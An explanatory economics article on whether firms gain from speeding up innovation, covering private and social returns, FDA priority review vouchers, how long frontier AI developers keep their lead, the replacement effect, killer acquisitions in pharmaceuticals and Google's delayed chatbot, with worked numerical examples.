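# Economic incentives for fast technological development, and whether corporate and cloud-funded research will accelerate or stall

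## What it means for a firm to gain from speed

Private companies do most of the research behind new technology and nearly all frontier research in artificial intelligence (AI). Investors and cloud-computing companies pay for much of it. The pace of this research therefore depends a good deal on how much firms expect to earn by moving fast, and people disagree about how much that is. Some expect corporate research to speed up as the money involved grows. Others think a company has too little to gain from a radical advance to pursue it for long, so progress will stall before reaching one. Some critics care less about the pace than about who ends up with the power.

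### Private and social return

The private return of an innovation is what it earns for the firm that makes it, while the social return is what it is worth to everyone, including that firm. Textbooks such as University of Hawaii's *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation* treat profit as only part of the social return, because other businesses and the public also gain from an idea without paying the inventor. Appropriability is the degree to which an inventor can keep the value of an invention, and economists' estimates of it differ widely.

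Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) note in *Measuring the Returns to R&D* that social returns to research can be smaller than private ones. That could happen when a new product mostly takes customers from a nearly identical rival product, so that the rival firm loses about as much as the innovating firm gains and users benefit little.

A profit-seeking firm makes decisions based on its private return, but saying that it "has an incentive to innovate" can mean that it gains from inventing something at all, from inventing it sooner, or from deploying it widely. Arguments about the pace of technology often fail to distinguish these incentives. A new drug illustrates how they differ.

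### The price of four months

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily takes 10 months to review a new medicine. A priority review shortens this to six (FDA, *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). A company that wins approval for a treatment for a rare childhood disease can receive a voucher for one priority review, which it may use on a different drug or sell. Congress renewed this programme in early 2026 (Lerner, Shehan and Porco, *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*, 2026).

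So speed has a market price here. In October 2026 the drug maker Ultragenyx (2026) announced an agreement to sell a voucher for $210 million. Prices had been climbing. Fierce Pharma's *Fortress sells FDA voucher for $205M after Zycubo approval last month* gives a range of $150–175 million for sales in 2025. The voucher saves the buyer about four months, and the buyer also pays the FDA a fee of about $2 million. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) points out in *우선심사 바우처* that the odds of approval stay the same. The sale price works out at a little over $52 million for each month saved, and the buyer presumably expects to gain at least that much, since it agreed to the price.

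For the seller, the same voucher rewards inventing a drug at all. Ultragenyx received it for a treatment for glycogen storage disease type Ia, a rare genetic condition with few patients to buy the drug. The company's finance chief said money from an earlier voucher sale had helped develop the treatment.

The gain from launching a product four months sooner depends on whether its earnings end on a fixed date or a fixed time after launch. Suppose a drug would bring in $600 million of profit a year for ten years, and the firm discounts future profit at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The drug is then worth about $3.79 billion on launch day. If the earnings stop on a fixed date, when a patent expires, a four-month delay loses the first four months of profit, worth about $197 million. If the ten years begin whenever the drug launches, the delay postpones all the profit but loses none of it,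 and costs the firm only about $124 million. The drug is a good investment in both cases, but spending $150 million to avoid the delay is worthwhile only if the expiry date is fixed.

In general, write V(T) for the expected profit, in today's money, from an invention that arrives at date T, and C for the extra cost of bringing it forward by a period Δ. The firm gains from speed when

V(T − Δ) − V(T) > C.

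A firm gains from inventing at all when V(T) exceeds the whole cost of the research. V(T) can be very large even when the difference between V(T − Δ) and V(T) is small, so a firm can badly want an invention and still have little reason to hurry.

A firm can profit from an invention without making it widely available. Suppose the $600 million comes from 12,000 patients whose insurers pay $51,000 a year each for a medicine that costs $1,000 to make. Another 30,000 patients could pay $11,000. If the firm has to charge everyone the same price, serving all 42,000 would earn it only $420 million after production costs, so it keeps the high price and leaves the 30,000 without the drug. AI companies also hold back some inventions, though for other reasons. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude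 chatbot, withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. The paper also counts internal use as a market for AI companies, since a developer can earn from a capability without selling access to it, for instance by targeting advertisements better.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. CNAS contrasts this with nuclear energy, where academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the weapons, and private companies entered about a decade later under a law written to let them in. With AI, companies lead while researchers are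 still discovering what the technology can do.

A developer's main expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, ahead of a share listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year and took in $16.3 billion of revenue. Compute spending equalled 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026). Revenue in that earlier period covered less than half of the compute bill, and investors' money had to cover the rest.

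Some of those investors also sell the compute. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft supply it with computing power, resell Claude to their customers, and compete with it. The largest cloud computing companies, such as these three, are called hyperscalers, and research they pay for in cash, credit or capacity is cloud-funded research. A developer often has to book capacity years ahead through a compute commitment, before it knows how much its customers will use.

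The contracts depend on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, with company guidance of $720–740 billion for 2026 as a whole. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the quarter and reports that most of it went on chips and server sites. These data centres serve ordinary customers as well as researchers, so the totals are not research budgets.

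### Accelerating, holding steady and stalling

Those figures all measure inputs, but whether research accelerates is a question about output. Output here means how much the best systems improve each year, on a scale where equal steps stand for equal proportional gains. For example, each step could be a doubling in the length of task that a system can finish. Research accelerates when the yearly gain grows, holds steady when the gain stays the same, and stalls when it falls close to zero and stays there. There is no agreed cut-off for "close to zero", but one disappointing model would not count as a stall.

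Whether progress counts as steady or accelerating depends on the scale. A system that handles one-hour tasks, then two-hour tasks a year later, then four-hour and eight-hour ones, is progressing steadily on a scale that counts doublings, although the number of hours it adds keeps rising.

By these definitions, spending can rise throughout a stall. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points of capability, with chip prices and research methods fixed. A developer that spends $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in successive years gains 10 points each time and holds steady. If it spends $120 billion and $140 billion in the next two years, its spending still rises, but it gains only 0.8 and 0.7 points. Capability can also rise on a flat budget if methods improve. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but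 we can't tell from that figure alone which of the three descriptions fits.

A radical timeline is the aim or forecast of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or some comparably disruptive technology, within years rather than decades. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable mental work, but definitions differ. CNAS requires human-level performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a stricter definition, quoted in the essay Keep the Future Human: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". CNAS also distinguishes AGI from transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society, because a very capable system might change little if few people adopt it.

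CNAS assumes that leading US developers will have "powerful AI", a looser term than AGI, within three to five years. The AI company staff it interviewed held a range of views, with no consensus. Someone who gives such a date may be predicting, setting a target or raising money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transforming society as central to AI companies' pitch to investors.

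### The stall argument

The case for expecting corporate research to stall has four premises.

1. Firms hurry only when earlier arrival raises expected profit (by more than the hurry costs).
2. Inventors keep little of the value that their inventions create.
3. A radical technology destroys profits that firms already earn, and perhaps the value of money itself.
4. Investors want returns sooner than radical research gives them.

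Therefore corporate research stops short of radical technology.

The imaginary drug with the fixed patent date illustrates the second premise. The four months gained by hurrying were worth $197 million and cost $150 million. If imitators take half of the profit, those months are worth only about $98 million, and hurrying is no longer profitable.

For the third, suppose there are no imitators, but the firm already sells an older medicine that earns $400 million a year and that the new drug will displace. The new drug then adds only $200 million a year to the firm's earnings, and four months of that is about $66 million. Economists call this weaker incentive for an established firm the replacement effect. The remark about money goes further. If machines came to do most paid work, prices, wages and perhaps property rights could change so much that profit would no longer buy what its owner wanted,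 and a forecast of profit would be a poor reason to build the machines.

The fourth premise concerns whether a project starts. Suppose a drug is ten years from launch and requires $1 billion today. The eventual profits are worth about $1.4 billion now to an investor who discounts at 10% a year, so the project goes ahead. At a 20% discount rate they are worth only about $350 million, and the project doesn't start. Once a drug is nearly ready, however, the less patient investor gains more from speed. If the ten years of earnings start at launch, a four-month delay costs that investor about $167 million, compared with $124 million for the more patient one.

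Low private returns alone would only slow research. For research to stop short, each further step must also cost more than the last, until one no longer pays for itself. An undated forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, makes a similar argument about AI. It says that each doubling of a model's size brings a smaller improvement than the one before, that a general system is harder to test than a narrow one, and that most firms would do better to hire people and buy tools that complement them than to spend money on a machine that replaces them. The post also concedes that in software the best product can earn many times what the second-best earns, so a tiny improvement might be very valuable to whoever makes it.

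The first premise assumes that firms follow profit. One commenter on *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* doubts that this describes the leading AI companies. The commenter says their founders believed in AGI and took it up when the subject was still taboo and other work looked more profitable. Such founders still need someone to pay for the compute, and the stall argument would then apply to whoever pays.

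### Two replies

One reply is that rivalry overrides the premises. The firm with the older medicine gained only $66 million from launching its successor four months early, because the new drug replaced sales of the old one. If a second company is ready to launch an equivalent drug, the firm will lose the $400 million a year whatever it does. If the market then goes to whoever launches first, the firm's choice is between $600 million a year and nothing. A firm can be in this position even if it would have preferred that nobody developed the drug. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus as reasoning in a similar way. On this reading, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

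The other reply is that development run by large companies causes entrenchment, whatever its pace. Entrenchment is a lasting increase in the ability of those who hold wealth or power to keep it against challengers. According to Keep the Future Human, companies really want the power to decide who gets access to advanced AI and how people use it. CNAS finds meaningful concentration in chips, data centres and models already, and thinks that vertical integration (one company working at several of these layers) and circular financing deals between the main companies may make it worse. Control inside a single company can be just as durable. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

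Rivalry, if it works as described, contradicts the stall argument. Entrenchment does not, because it concerns who holds power, while the stall argument concerns how fast capability grows. Fast progress might unseat today's leaders or extend their lead, and slow progress might let challengers catch up or leave them without new products to compete with. For example, the firm with the older medicine could shelve its successor. If no rival had a newer medicine to sell, patients would wait and the firm would keep collecting its $400 million a year.

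## How much of an invention's value the inventor keeps

The stall argument's second premise, that inventors keep little of the value their inventions create, seems to be true on average. Firms may still have reason to hurry, because the gain from speed also depends on how long a firm stays ahead of its imitators and whether launching earlier would lengthen that lead.

### Why knowledge is hard to own

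In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explains why information, the product of research, is hard to sell. A buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Buyers also can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. An inventor could keep the discovery secret and use it alone, but using it productively reveals at least part of it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

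Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, researchers discover that a metal resists high heat, and a patent might make manufacturers pay to use the metal for that purpose. But another inventor who hears of the discovery and tests chemically related metals has also used the information, and a law that charged for every such use would be hopelessly complicated. Arrow therefore expects private firms to spend too little on research, especially on basic research, because its main product is a starting point for other researchers. Risk makes this worse, because nobody can fully insure a research project without weakening the researchers' motive to succeed.

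Arrow also gives a reason why inventors might keep a smaller share of the value of radical inventions than of small ones, even with perfect patents. Suppose competing firms make a product for $60 a unit and sell 40 units at that price, and each $1 cut in the price would sell one more. An inventor who lowers the production cost to $50 can charge the firms a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60, and the inventor collects $400, which is the entire gain. Now suppose the inventor lowers the cost to $10. A royalty of $50 would bring in $2,000, but a royalty of $45 brings in $2,025, because the price drops to $55 and sales rise to 45 units. The lower price also gives customers a gain of about $212, which the inventor doesn't capture.

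The difference is larger if we compare the inventor's income with what the invention would be worth if everyone could buy at production cost. The inventor of the small improvement gets 89% of that amount, and the inventor of the radical one gets 62%. Arrow calls this bias against major inventions tentative, and 62% is still a generous share. It assumes that nobody can use the invention without paying. (Arrow's paper also contains the replacement effect.)

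### What innovators have kept

William Nordhaus's 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the US economy outside farming kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the profits that firms earn by capturing the returns from their innovations. Nordhaus reasoned that when an innovation lowers production costs, the innovator's profit rises if it can keep the saving, but if competitors copy the innovation, prices fall and customers get the saving instead. He based his estimate on a comparison of productivity growth with profits. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the value.

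The 2% comes from Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 7% of the value at first and his judgment that competition erodes their profits by about 20% a year. If an innovation saves society $1 a year forever, the saving is worth $11.11 today at a 9% discount rate. The innovator's income, which starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20% annually, is worth about 24 cents today, or 2.2% of the total. If profits eroded by only 10% a year, the share would be 3.3%. The share is therefore fairly sensitive to the erosion rate, which Nordhaus partly had to guess, but no plausible rate would make it large.

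A bigger problem is that productivity growth includes gains no firm was trying to own, such as those from university science or from workers getting better at their jobs, so a company's share of the value of its own inventions could be well above 2%. The figure is also an average, and an investor considering a frontier AI company cares about the exceptions.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, measure something else, namely how much society gains for each dollar it spends on research. They imagine that the United States stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. The country saves a year of research spending, which is about 2.7% of national income. Every later level of productivity arrives a year late, so people are 1.8% poorer than they would have been in each following year. With a discount rate of 5%, the ratio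 of benefit to cost is

(g/r) / (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 ≈ 13.3,

where g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is research spending as a share of national income. A dollar of research yields about $13.30 of benefits on average. Because the calculation uses the whole economy, it includes failed projects and cancels out profits that one firm merely takes from another.

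This method credits measured research with all growth in income per person, which is surely too much. If half of that growth came from ideas that cost nothing to find or use, the return would halve. New ideas may also need new equipment before anyone benefits from them, as AI models need data centres. When Jones and Summers include the cost of such investment, the return falls to between $4 and $5.30. A ten-year delay before research pays off would reduce the original $13.30 to $8.10. They consider about $5 a conservative estimate, and think that counting longer lives or better products could raise it to $10 or $20. Their estimates for an additional dollar of research, rather than the average dollar, range from $3.70 to $11.40.

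Nordhaus's 2% is not a firm's whole income from an innovation. He counts only the profit above a normal return on capital, and a company has already paid its researchers before it reports any profit. This is probably the main reason that multiplying the two results gives a misleadingly low return on research. Two percent of $13.30 is 27 cents, which would make research a terrible investment, yet companies pay for a great deal of it.

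If a dollar of research gains society $13.30, a firm must keep 7.5% of that value to recover its spending, or 20% if the gain is $5. Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that customers and imitators receive most of the value of innovation, but much weaker evidence that research is unprofitable.

### What a lead is worth

A company that can't own an invention may still earn a lot before anyone copies it. Suppose a product earns a monthly profit π until rivals copy it L months after launch, when the profit disappears. At a monthly discount rate r, the product is worth

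V = π(1 − e^(−rL))/r

on launch day. With a profit of $1 billion a month and a discount rate of 1% a month, a lead of 4 months is worth about $3.9 billion, and a lead of 24 months about $21.3 billion. If the profit lasted forever, it would be worth $100 billion.

This is the value of having the invention at all. The value of speed depends on how rivals respond when the leader hurries. If they always need four months to copy a product after its launch, launching a month earlier just moves the same $3.9 billion forward by a month, and the company gains only about $0.04 billion. If they will arrive on a particular date whatever the leader does, launching a month earlier adds a month of profit, or about $1 billion. The rivals' arrival date is like the patent's expiry date for the imaginary drug, except that the leader may be able to influence when rivals arrive.

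Most real cases probably fall between these. If rivals also gain a fraction φ of the leader's time saving, launching a month earlier is worth roughly π(1 − φe^(−rL)) to the leader. If rivals arrive half a month earlier for each month the leader saves, φ is one half, and the leader with the four-month lead gains about $0.52 billion.

### How long a lead lasts in AI

A useful measure for AI is how soon an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, catches up with the best closed models. Once it does, any company with suitable chips can sell the same capability, and the price should fall towards the cost of running the model. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On the index it used, which combines the results of many tests, the average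 gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so there is no sign here of leads getting much longer.

The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests, so an open model could look closer to the frontier than it is in customers' use. At $1 billion a month, a true lead of eight months would be worth about $7.7 billion, almost twice as much as a lead of four. The lead could also be shorter than the open-model lag, because a closed rival can match the leader before any open model does.

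Measurements of this kind also cover only leads that have already ended. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on another combined index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the length of its lead could not be known until an open model reached that score too.

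One way to catch up is distillation. A company sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. Arrow's point that using information reveals it applies almost literally here, since every answer a developer sells is possible training material. Distillation also reduces the reward for speed. A follower that relies on a rival's answers can't start until it has access to the rival's model. If the leader releases a month earlier, the follower can start a month earlier, so φ is close to one. For a follower that does its own research on its own chips, φ is close to zero, because it will finish at about the same time whatever the leader does.

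A four-month lag is compatible with either explanation. Models that a developer keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could help distinguish the two. If followers match such a model as quickly as they match released ones, they can't be doing it mainly by copying its answers. Even then, they might have learned from published papers or by hiring the leader's staff.

### Falling prices and repeated leads

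Falling prices are another indication of how quickly an AI developer loses its advantage. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score with frontier models falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Its estimates for other levels of performance range from 9 to 900 per year, but the fastest falls are recent and may not continue.

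Suppose no rival ever copies the product outright, but the profit from it falls tenfold each year along with its price. If the profit starts at $1 billion a month, the product is worth about $5 billion, about the same as a five-month lead. If the profit falls fivefold each year instead, the product is worth about $6.9 billion. Both figures are close to what the open-weight lag implies.

These falling prices are consistent with healthy profits, because a better chip or a more efficient model also lowers the developer's costs, and customers may buy ten times as much when the price falls tenfold. But the trends do imply that a developer can't charge a 2025 price for a 2025 capability for long, and has to keep offering either lower prices or better models.

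A developer in this position can earn $1 billion a month without interruption if it releases a better model every four months, just as rivals match the previous one. But each model has to pay for itself in four months, so the developer can't profitably spend more than $3.9 billion on any of them. With 24-month leads, it could spend up to $21.3 billion on each. Weak appropriability therefore limits how much a developer can profitably spend on the next model, which supports the stall argument if each model costs more than the last. It also gives the developer a stronger reason to keep working, because its profit ends four months after its last release. A developer with a 24-month lead could stop work for a year and still be earning.

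### Which companies get paid

The developer may keep little even where AI companies as a group keep a lot. CNAS divides the industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud services), general-purpose models, and the applications that other companies build on them. Chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from the AI boom. CNAS considers it much less clear how models and applications will make a profit, and doesn't predict which of the three will profit most. It is also unclear how many customers will settle for "good enough" AI, which many suppliers could offer at a low price.

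Suppose an insurer saves $100 by using AI to process claims, and pays an application company $30 for the service. The application company pays $15 of this to the model's developer. If the developer spends 55% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, it has $6.75 left for salaries, other costs and profit. The insurer keeps $70, the application company has $15 before its own costs, and the suppliers of compute receive $8.25. The developer might respond by selling directly to insurers or designing its own chips. CNAS reports that companies throughout the industry are seeking positions that protect them from competition, while worrying about concentration among their suppliers and customers.

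The pace of research depends less on whether the developer or the chip company gets the money if the chip company is willing to pay for the next model. A supplier that earns more when models improve may have reason to finance them even if the developer's own profits don't justify the cost.

### A small share of a very large value

People who expect firms to pursue radical AI can accept all this and reply that 2% of an enormous value is still a fortune. Suppose the world's workers earn a round $50 trillion a year. Two percent is $1 trillion, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. If AI could do only a tenth of the world's paid work, the same share would be $100 billion a year, and several developers might have to share it. The argument is much stronger for AI that can do nearly every job than for the systems that come before it.

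The wage bill is also a poor measure of what AI labour would sell for. The forum post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes two economic principles that conflict here. Historically, as the number of workers grew, they found more useful things to do, and labour kept its value. If AGI behaved like additional workers, its price would stay high. But manufactured goods tend to become cheaper as companies learn to make them in large numbers, and AGI would run on manufactured chips. The post argues that the price at any moment depends on whether demand or supply is growing faster, and that taking both principles seriously leads to economic growth far above 100% a year, which has no precedent.

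The author guesses that a superhuman AGI would need well under 10 cents' worth of chips and electricity an hour. If human work costs $20 an hour on average, $50 trillion buys 2.5 trillion hours. At 10 cents an hour, the same work would bring in only $250 billion, and none of that would be profit for the developer if competition had pushed the price down to the cost of chips and electricity. Demand could grow enough at this price to make total sales far larger, but selling more hours at cost would add no profit. To make a large profit, the developer needs to keep its price above its costs, which again requires a lead over rivals or some other protection from them.

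### Keeping customers after rivals catch up

The lead-time formula underestimates profit because it assumes that all profit vanishes on the day a rival catches up. Companies that have built software around one model need time and money to switch. Their employees get used to the model, and its developer can learn from users where it fails. If 30% of customers stay for another 20 months after the four-month lead ends and keep paying the old price, the product is worth about $9.1 billion instead of $3.9 billion.

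Such habits can also increase the gain from speed. Suppose the rival's arrival date is fixed, and one more month alone in the market would raise the share of customers who stay from 30% to 35%. Launching a month earlier would then bring in almost $0.9 billion on top of the $1 billion from the extra month itself. The effect could be much larger in a market where most customers end up with a single supplier.

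However, customers would behave like this only if they were very attached to a model. If the price of a given capability falls fivefold in a year, customers still paying the old price after that year could cut their bill by 80% by switching. The developer can match the lower price to keep them, but it then gives up much of the $5.2 billion unless its own costs have fallen too.

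## Why an established firm may hold back a product that replaces its own

A company that has kept more customers risks more profit when it launches a better product. The stall argument's third premise depends partly on this risk, because it assumes that firms will avoid a technology that destroys their existing profits. The potential loss discourages a firm less when the new product would earn large profits or when someone else could launch it first.

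### The replacement effect in numbers

Suppose an established firm, which economists call an incumbent, expects its product to earn $100 million over the next ten years. A new product would earn $150 million but end all sales of the old one. The incumbent would gain only $50 million by launching it, while a newcomer with no old product would gain the full $150 million. If the research costs $80 million, only the newcomer goes ahead. Losing sales of the old product also reduces the incumbent's gain from launching sooner, as it did for the firm with the older medicine.

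Arrow derived the replacement effect by comparing a monopolist that nobody can challenge with an outside inventor who licenses an invention to competing firms. In the earlier example of the $60 product, the outside inventor collected $400 by cutting the production cost to $50, and $2,025 by cutting it to $10. With the same customers, a monopolist would already be charging $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. At a cost of $50, it would charge $75, sell 25 units and earn $625, so it would gain only $225. At a cost of $10, it would gain $1,625.

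The monopolist gains less from an invention than an outside inventor would. This shortfall is $400 for the radical invention and $175 for the less radical one, but as a share of the outside inventor's gain it falls from 44% to 20% when the invention is radical. Arrow proved that this pattern is general and that the shortfall never exceeds the old profit. If a product were worth $10 billion, an incumbent with $100 million to lose would want it almost as much as a newcomer would. The replacement effect is therefore a poor reason to expect firms to avoid radical technology in particular, unless their old profits are also enormous.

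A new product can be better for its users and still earn less than the old one. If the old product earns $100 million and the new one would earn $60 million, the incumbent loses $40 million by replacing the old product with it, even if the research is free. A newcomer would still gain $60 million.

Arrow's proof covers cheaper ways of making the same product. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains that the analysis is more complicated for new products, because an incumbent can sell the old and new versions to different customers. If the new product earns $150 million and destroys only $30 million of the old profit, the incumbent gains $120 million. In some models it gains more than a newcomer would, because the newcomer sells only the new product and must compete with the old one.

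### If a newcomer would launch it anyway

Arrow's monopolist can ignore an invention and keep its old profit. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that can't, because a newcomer is trying to patent the same invention. Suppose the incumbent would earn $150 million if it patented the invention first. If the newcomer did so instead, the incumbent would earn $40 million and the newcomer $80 million. The patent is therefore worth $110 million to the incumbent and only $80 million to the newcomer, so the incumbent can outbid the newcomer.

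Let M be the incumbent's profit if it alone controls the new product, and let Dᵢ and Dₙ be the profits of the incumbent and the newcomer if the newcomer wins. The incumbent has more to gain when

M − Dᵢ > Dₙ, or equivalently M > Dᵢ + Dₙ.

In other words, a monopoly's profit ($150 million here) must exceed the two rivals' joint profit ($120 million). This condition usually holds because competitors undercut each other's prices. It doesn't include the old profit of $100 million, because the incumbent can't keep that profit whichever firm wins. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the newcomer would earn the whole $150 million if it wins, and the incumbent would earn nothing. Each firm then gains $150 million by winning, so the incumbent has no advantage.

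The result depends on strong assumptions: the firm that spends the most is nearly certain to win, the patent blocks every other way into the market, and the newcomer cannot sell the patent to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected to the last of these and argued that if firms can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research will always win. In the example, the newcomer could then sell the patent to the incumbent for between $80 million and $110 million. The incumbent would still end up with the product, but the prospect of the sale would have given the newcomer a stronger reason to invent.

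Jennifer Reinganum changed the assumption about certainty in 1983. In her model, as Gilbert describes it, spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month but never guarantees it. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so its own research brings that income to an end sooner. A simplified calculation shows the difference this makes. Let q be the chance that the newcomer would get the patent if the incumbent didn't. By winning, the incumbent gains, in millions of dollars,

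150 − [100(1 − q) + 40q] = 50 + 60q.

The incumbent's gain rises from Arrow's $50 million when q is zero to Gilbert and Newbery's $110 million when q is one. The newcomer gains $80 million whatever q is, so the incumbent has the stronger incentive only if q is above one half. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent gains $(50 + 100q) million and the newcomer gains $150 million, so the incumbent has the weaker incentive unless the newcomer is certain to succeed.

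Reinganum (1984) replied to Gilbert and Newbery in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluding that the incumbent would invest less than its challenger and win the patent less than half the time. In his survey, Gilbert accepts this for radical inventions. But when the old product is a close substitute for the new one, he finds plausible examples in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much as the challenger, even with uncertainty.

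### Hard-disk makers

Hard disk makers had to replace their products repeatedly as drives shrank from 14 inches to 2.5. Only about half of the established manufacturers ever moved to a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) investigates why, using the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. The whole industry knew which sizes were coming, so the study examines how soon firms brought a known product to market, not who invented it.

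Established firms might have been slow to adopt the new drives because they feared losing sales of old ones, or because large, old organisations are bad at new things. Igami estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and how a firm's profit depended on its competitors. He then worked out what adoption costs would best explain what firms did, assuming they looked ahead and anticipated their rivals' moves. Finally, he simulated the industry with one motive removed at a time.

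In the basic simulation, the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of incumbents. The gap fell to 5.3 points when Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, so that the one developing new drives could ignore sales of the old ones. When he instead made firms ignore the effect of their decisions on rivals, the gap grew to 16.5 points. Protecting old sales therefore slowed incumbents' adoption, while the incentive to discourage competitors sped it up. In the published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to the loss of old sales.

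The simulations also suggest that an incumbent that waited could end up never adopting the new drives. Its chance of adopting them peaked at 37% a year, just before demand took off in 1988, and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, so another had little to gain by joining them.

Incompetence probably doesn't explain the incumbents' delay, since adopting the new drives cost them less than half as much as it cost newcomers. But the newcomers' cost includes entering the industry, and Igami could not calculate standard errors for these estimates, so we don't know how precise they are. The market also had far more competitors than frontier AI has, with 178 firms counted over 23 years.

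### Buying a project in order to drop it

An incumbent can also protect its old profit by buying the newcomer. Suppose a start-up needs to spend another $70 million to finish a product that would then earn it $80 million, so finishing is worth $10 million. An incumbent that bought the project would rather drop it and keep its old profit of $100 million than finish it and make $80 million after costs. If the start-up succeeded, the incumbent's profit would fall to $40 million, so it would be willing to pay up to $60 million for a project worth $10 million to the start-up.

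*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for cases where a company bought a competing drug project to shut it down, among more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies. A project counted as overlapping if it treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than projects bought by companies with no overlap. The two groups had developed at about the same rate before the purchase.

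The details of the pattern fit the replacement effect. The drop appeared mainly where the buyer had few competitors and the patent on its existing drug still had a long time to run. The result also held for start-ups with a single drug, so buyers weren't simply keeping the best project from a group. Buyers don't seem to have wanted the staff either, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for them. Purchases of overlapping projects were also unusually common just below the price at which a company must notify the US competition authorities.

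Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, made to shut down a potential competitor's project. *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a commentary from the consultancy Economists Incorporated, calls the evidence strong but not definitive and questions how much the effect matters. Only about 20% of acquired projects continue, and few of those reach patients. Applying the 23.4% reduction for overlapping projects to that rate suggests that about five in every hundred stop because of who bought them, and most of these would probably have failed anyway. The prospect of selling to an incumbent at a high price may also encourage people to start drug companies, so Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether such purchases do more harm than good.

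### Google and its chatbot

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The company announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't offer it to the public as a general chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later.

Google's case looks like the replacement effect followed by Gilbert and Newbery's reversal. Google's main product was search, and advertisers paid for places beside the results. They mostly pay when somebody clicks, according to The Indian Express' *Why Google's advertising business is worrying investors amidst an AI stock selloff* (2026). A chatbot that answers the question directly gives the user less reason to click on anything. Advertising still brought in about 64% of the $127.6 billion in revenue earned by Alphabet,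 Google's parent company, in the third quarter of 2026.

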